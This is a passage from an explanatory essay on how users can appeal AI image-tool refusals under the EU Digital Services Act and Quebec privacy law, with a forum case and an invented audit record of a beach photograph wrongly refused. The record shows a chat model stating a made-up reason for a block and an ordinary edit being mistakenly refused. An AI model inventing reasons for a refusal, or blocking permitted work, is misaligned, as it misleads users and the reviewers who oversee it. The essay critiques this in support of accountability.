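The designation may help researchers more than individual users. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and undergo independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request data relevant to those risks. A research team could argue that widespread mistaken refusals affect freedom of expression, and request records that outside auditors normally lack. OpenAI might reply that the designation covers search, not pictures.

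### Quebec's broader duty

Outside the EU, Quebec imposes a duty that comes closer to covering the request. Since September 2023, section 12.1 of its private-sector privacy act has applied to businesses that use personal information to make decisions exclusively by automated means. A business must tell the person that the decision is automated no later than when it announces the decision. On request, it must give the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision. It must also let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

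The section does not require a legal or similarly significant effect, and "led to" is causal language. If a woman in Montreal uploads a portrait of herself and a filter rejects it because it classifies her as a minor, she seems to have a reasonable claim to the real reason. In the case of the beach photograph, the person concerned may be her father, as under the GDPR. It is also uncertain whether a refused edit counts as a "decision".

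### Where a user can appeal

OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page, lists an AI chat on its support site as the contact point for users in the EU, and also gives a telephone number. The DSA requires a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. The form for reporting illegal content is for people who want something removed. The page mentions appeals but doesn't explain how to make one when a picture is refused. The route matters to many people, since OpenAI reports about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU.

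One developer's experience suggests that the appeal route can be hard to follow. *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a blocked request for an artistic picture of a woman in transparent plastic film. The error message gave the category "sexual", a request number and an instruction to contact OpenAI if the block seemed mistaken. The support chatbot first told the developer to appeal through the help centre. When the developer couldn't find a way to do that, the chatbot said there was no formal appeal process through the API and suggested changing the prompt. Other forum members recommended asking the chatbot for a human or sending an email.

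This is one user's account, and a support chatbot is not a reliable authority on company policy. The refusal may also have been right, since the prompt asked for material that "reveals her form". But the developer had no clear way to get a person to decide whether it was. Other companies' products may be no better, since few of the policies that Gao and colleagues examined set out a clear way to appeal.

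A large company could manage human review of appeals, though developers might object that it is impractical at this scale. Gao and colleagues mention that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of US political campaigns before the 2024 election. If users had appealed 1% of those refusals and each case had taken five minutes to review, the work would have taken about 208 hours. Making appeals easy would increase their number, however, and some would come from people testing how to get round the filters.

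### The record that an appeal needs

A reviewer who sees only the request and the refusal message can decide whether the policy allowed the edit, but not whether the message named the operative reason. For that, the developer must record what each component received and returned at the time. An invented record for the beach photograph might look like this:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Policy and model versions | Those in use on the day |
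| Text sent to the image tool | 90 words, which the chat model wrote from her short request |
| Earlier pictures and account limits applied | None |
| Prompt check | Passed |
| Check on the uploaded photograph | Nudity 0.91 (limit 0.80), public figure 0.12 (limit 0.70) |
| Finished picture | None, because the image model did not run |
| Information returned to the chat model | "Blocked", with no category |
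| Message to the user | "The photograph shows a public figure" |

The reviewer can see immediately why the message was unfaithful. The check blocked the photograph as nudity, but the chat model received no category and supplied its own reason. The record doesn't show which part of the photograph raised the score. To find out, the reviewer can submit one copy with a shirt painted over the father's chest and another that the editing software has reproduced without changes. If the first scores 0.08 and the second 0.90, his bare chest was the cause.

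When the chat model declines without calling the image tool, there are no scores to look up. The developer would need the whole conversation, any system messages, the model's settings and its chain of thought, if it has one. Since the chain of thought may omit what actually caused the refusal, the reviewer would also have to repeat the request with the suspected feature changed.

If the policy allows ordinary beach photographs, the reviewer should deliver the sunset image, tell the woman that the first explanation was wrong, and report the error to the people who maintain the filter. The developer could also keep a record of the ruling and test later versions of the system on similar photographs. That would give its stated rules some of the binding force they need for the comparison with a court to hold.

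Such records raise privacy concerns because they may contain photographs of people who have never used the product. Some blocked pictures may also be illegal to keep. A developer could store the scores, versions and messages for six months but delete ordinary pictures after 30 days unless somebody appeals. The woman could upload the beach photograph again for a later appeal. The user never had a copy of a blocked output, so the developer would need to save the settings and random seed to recreate it.
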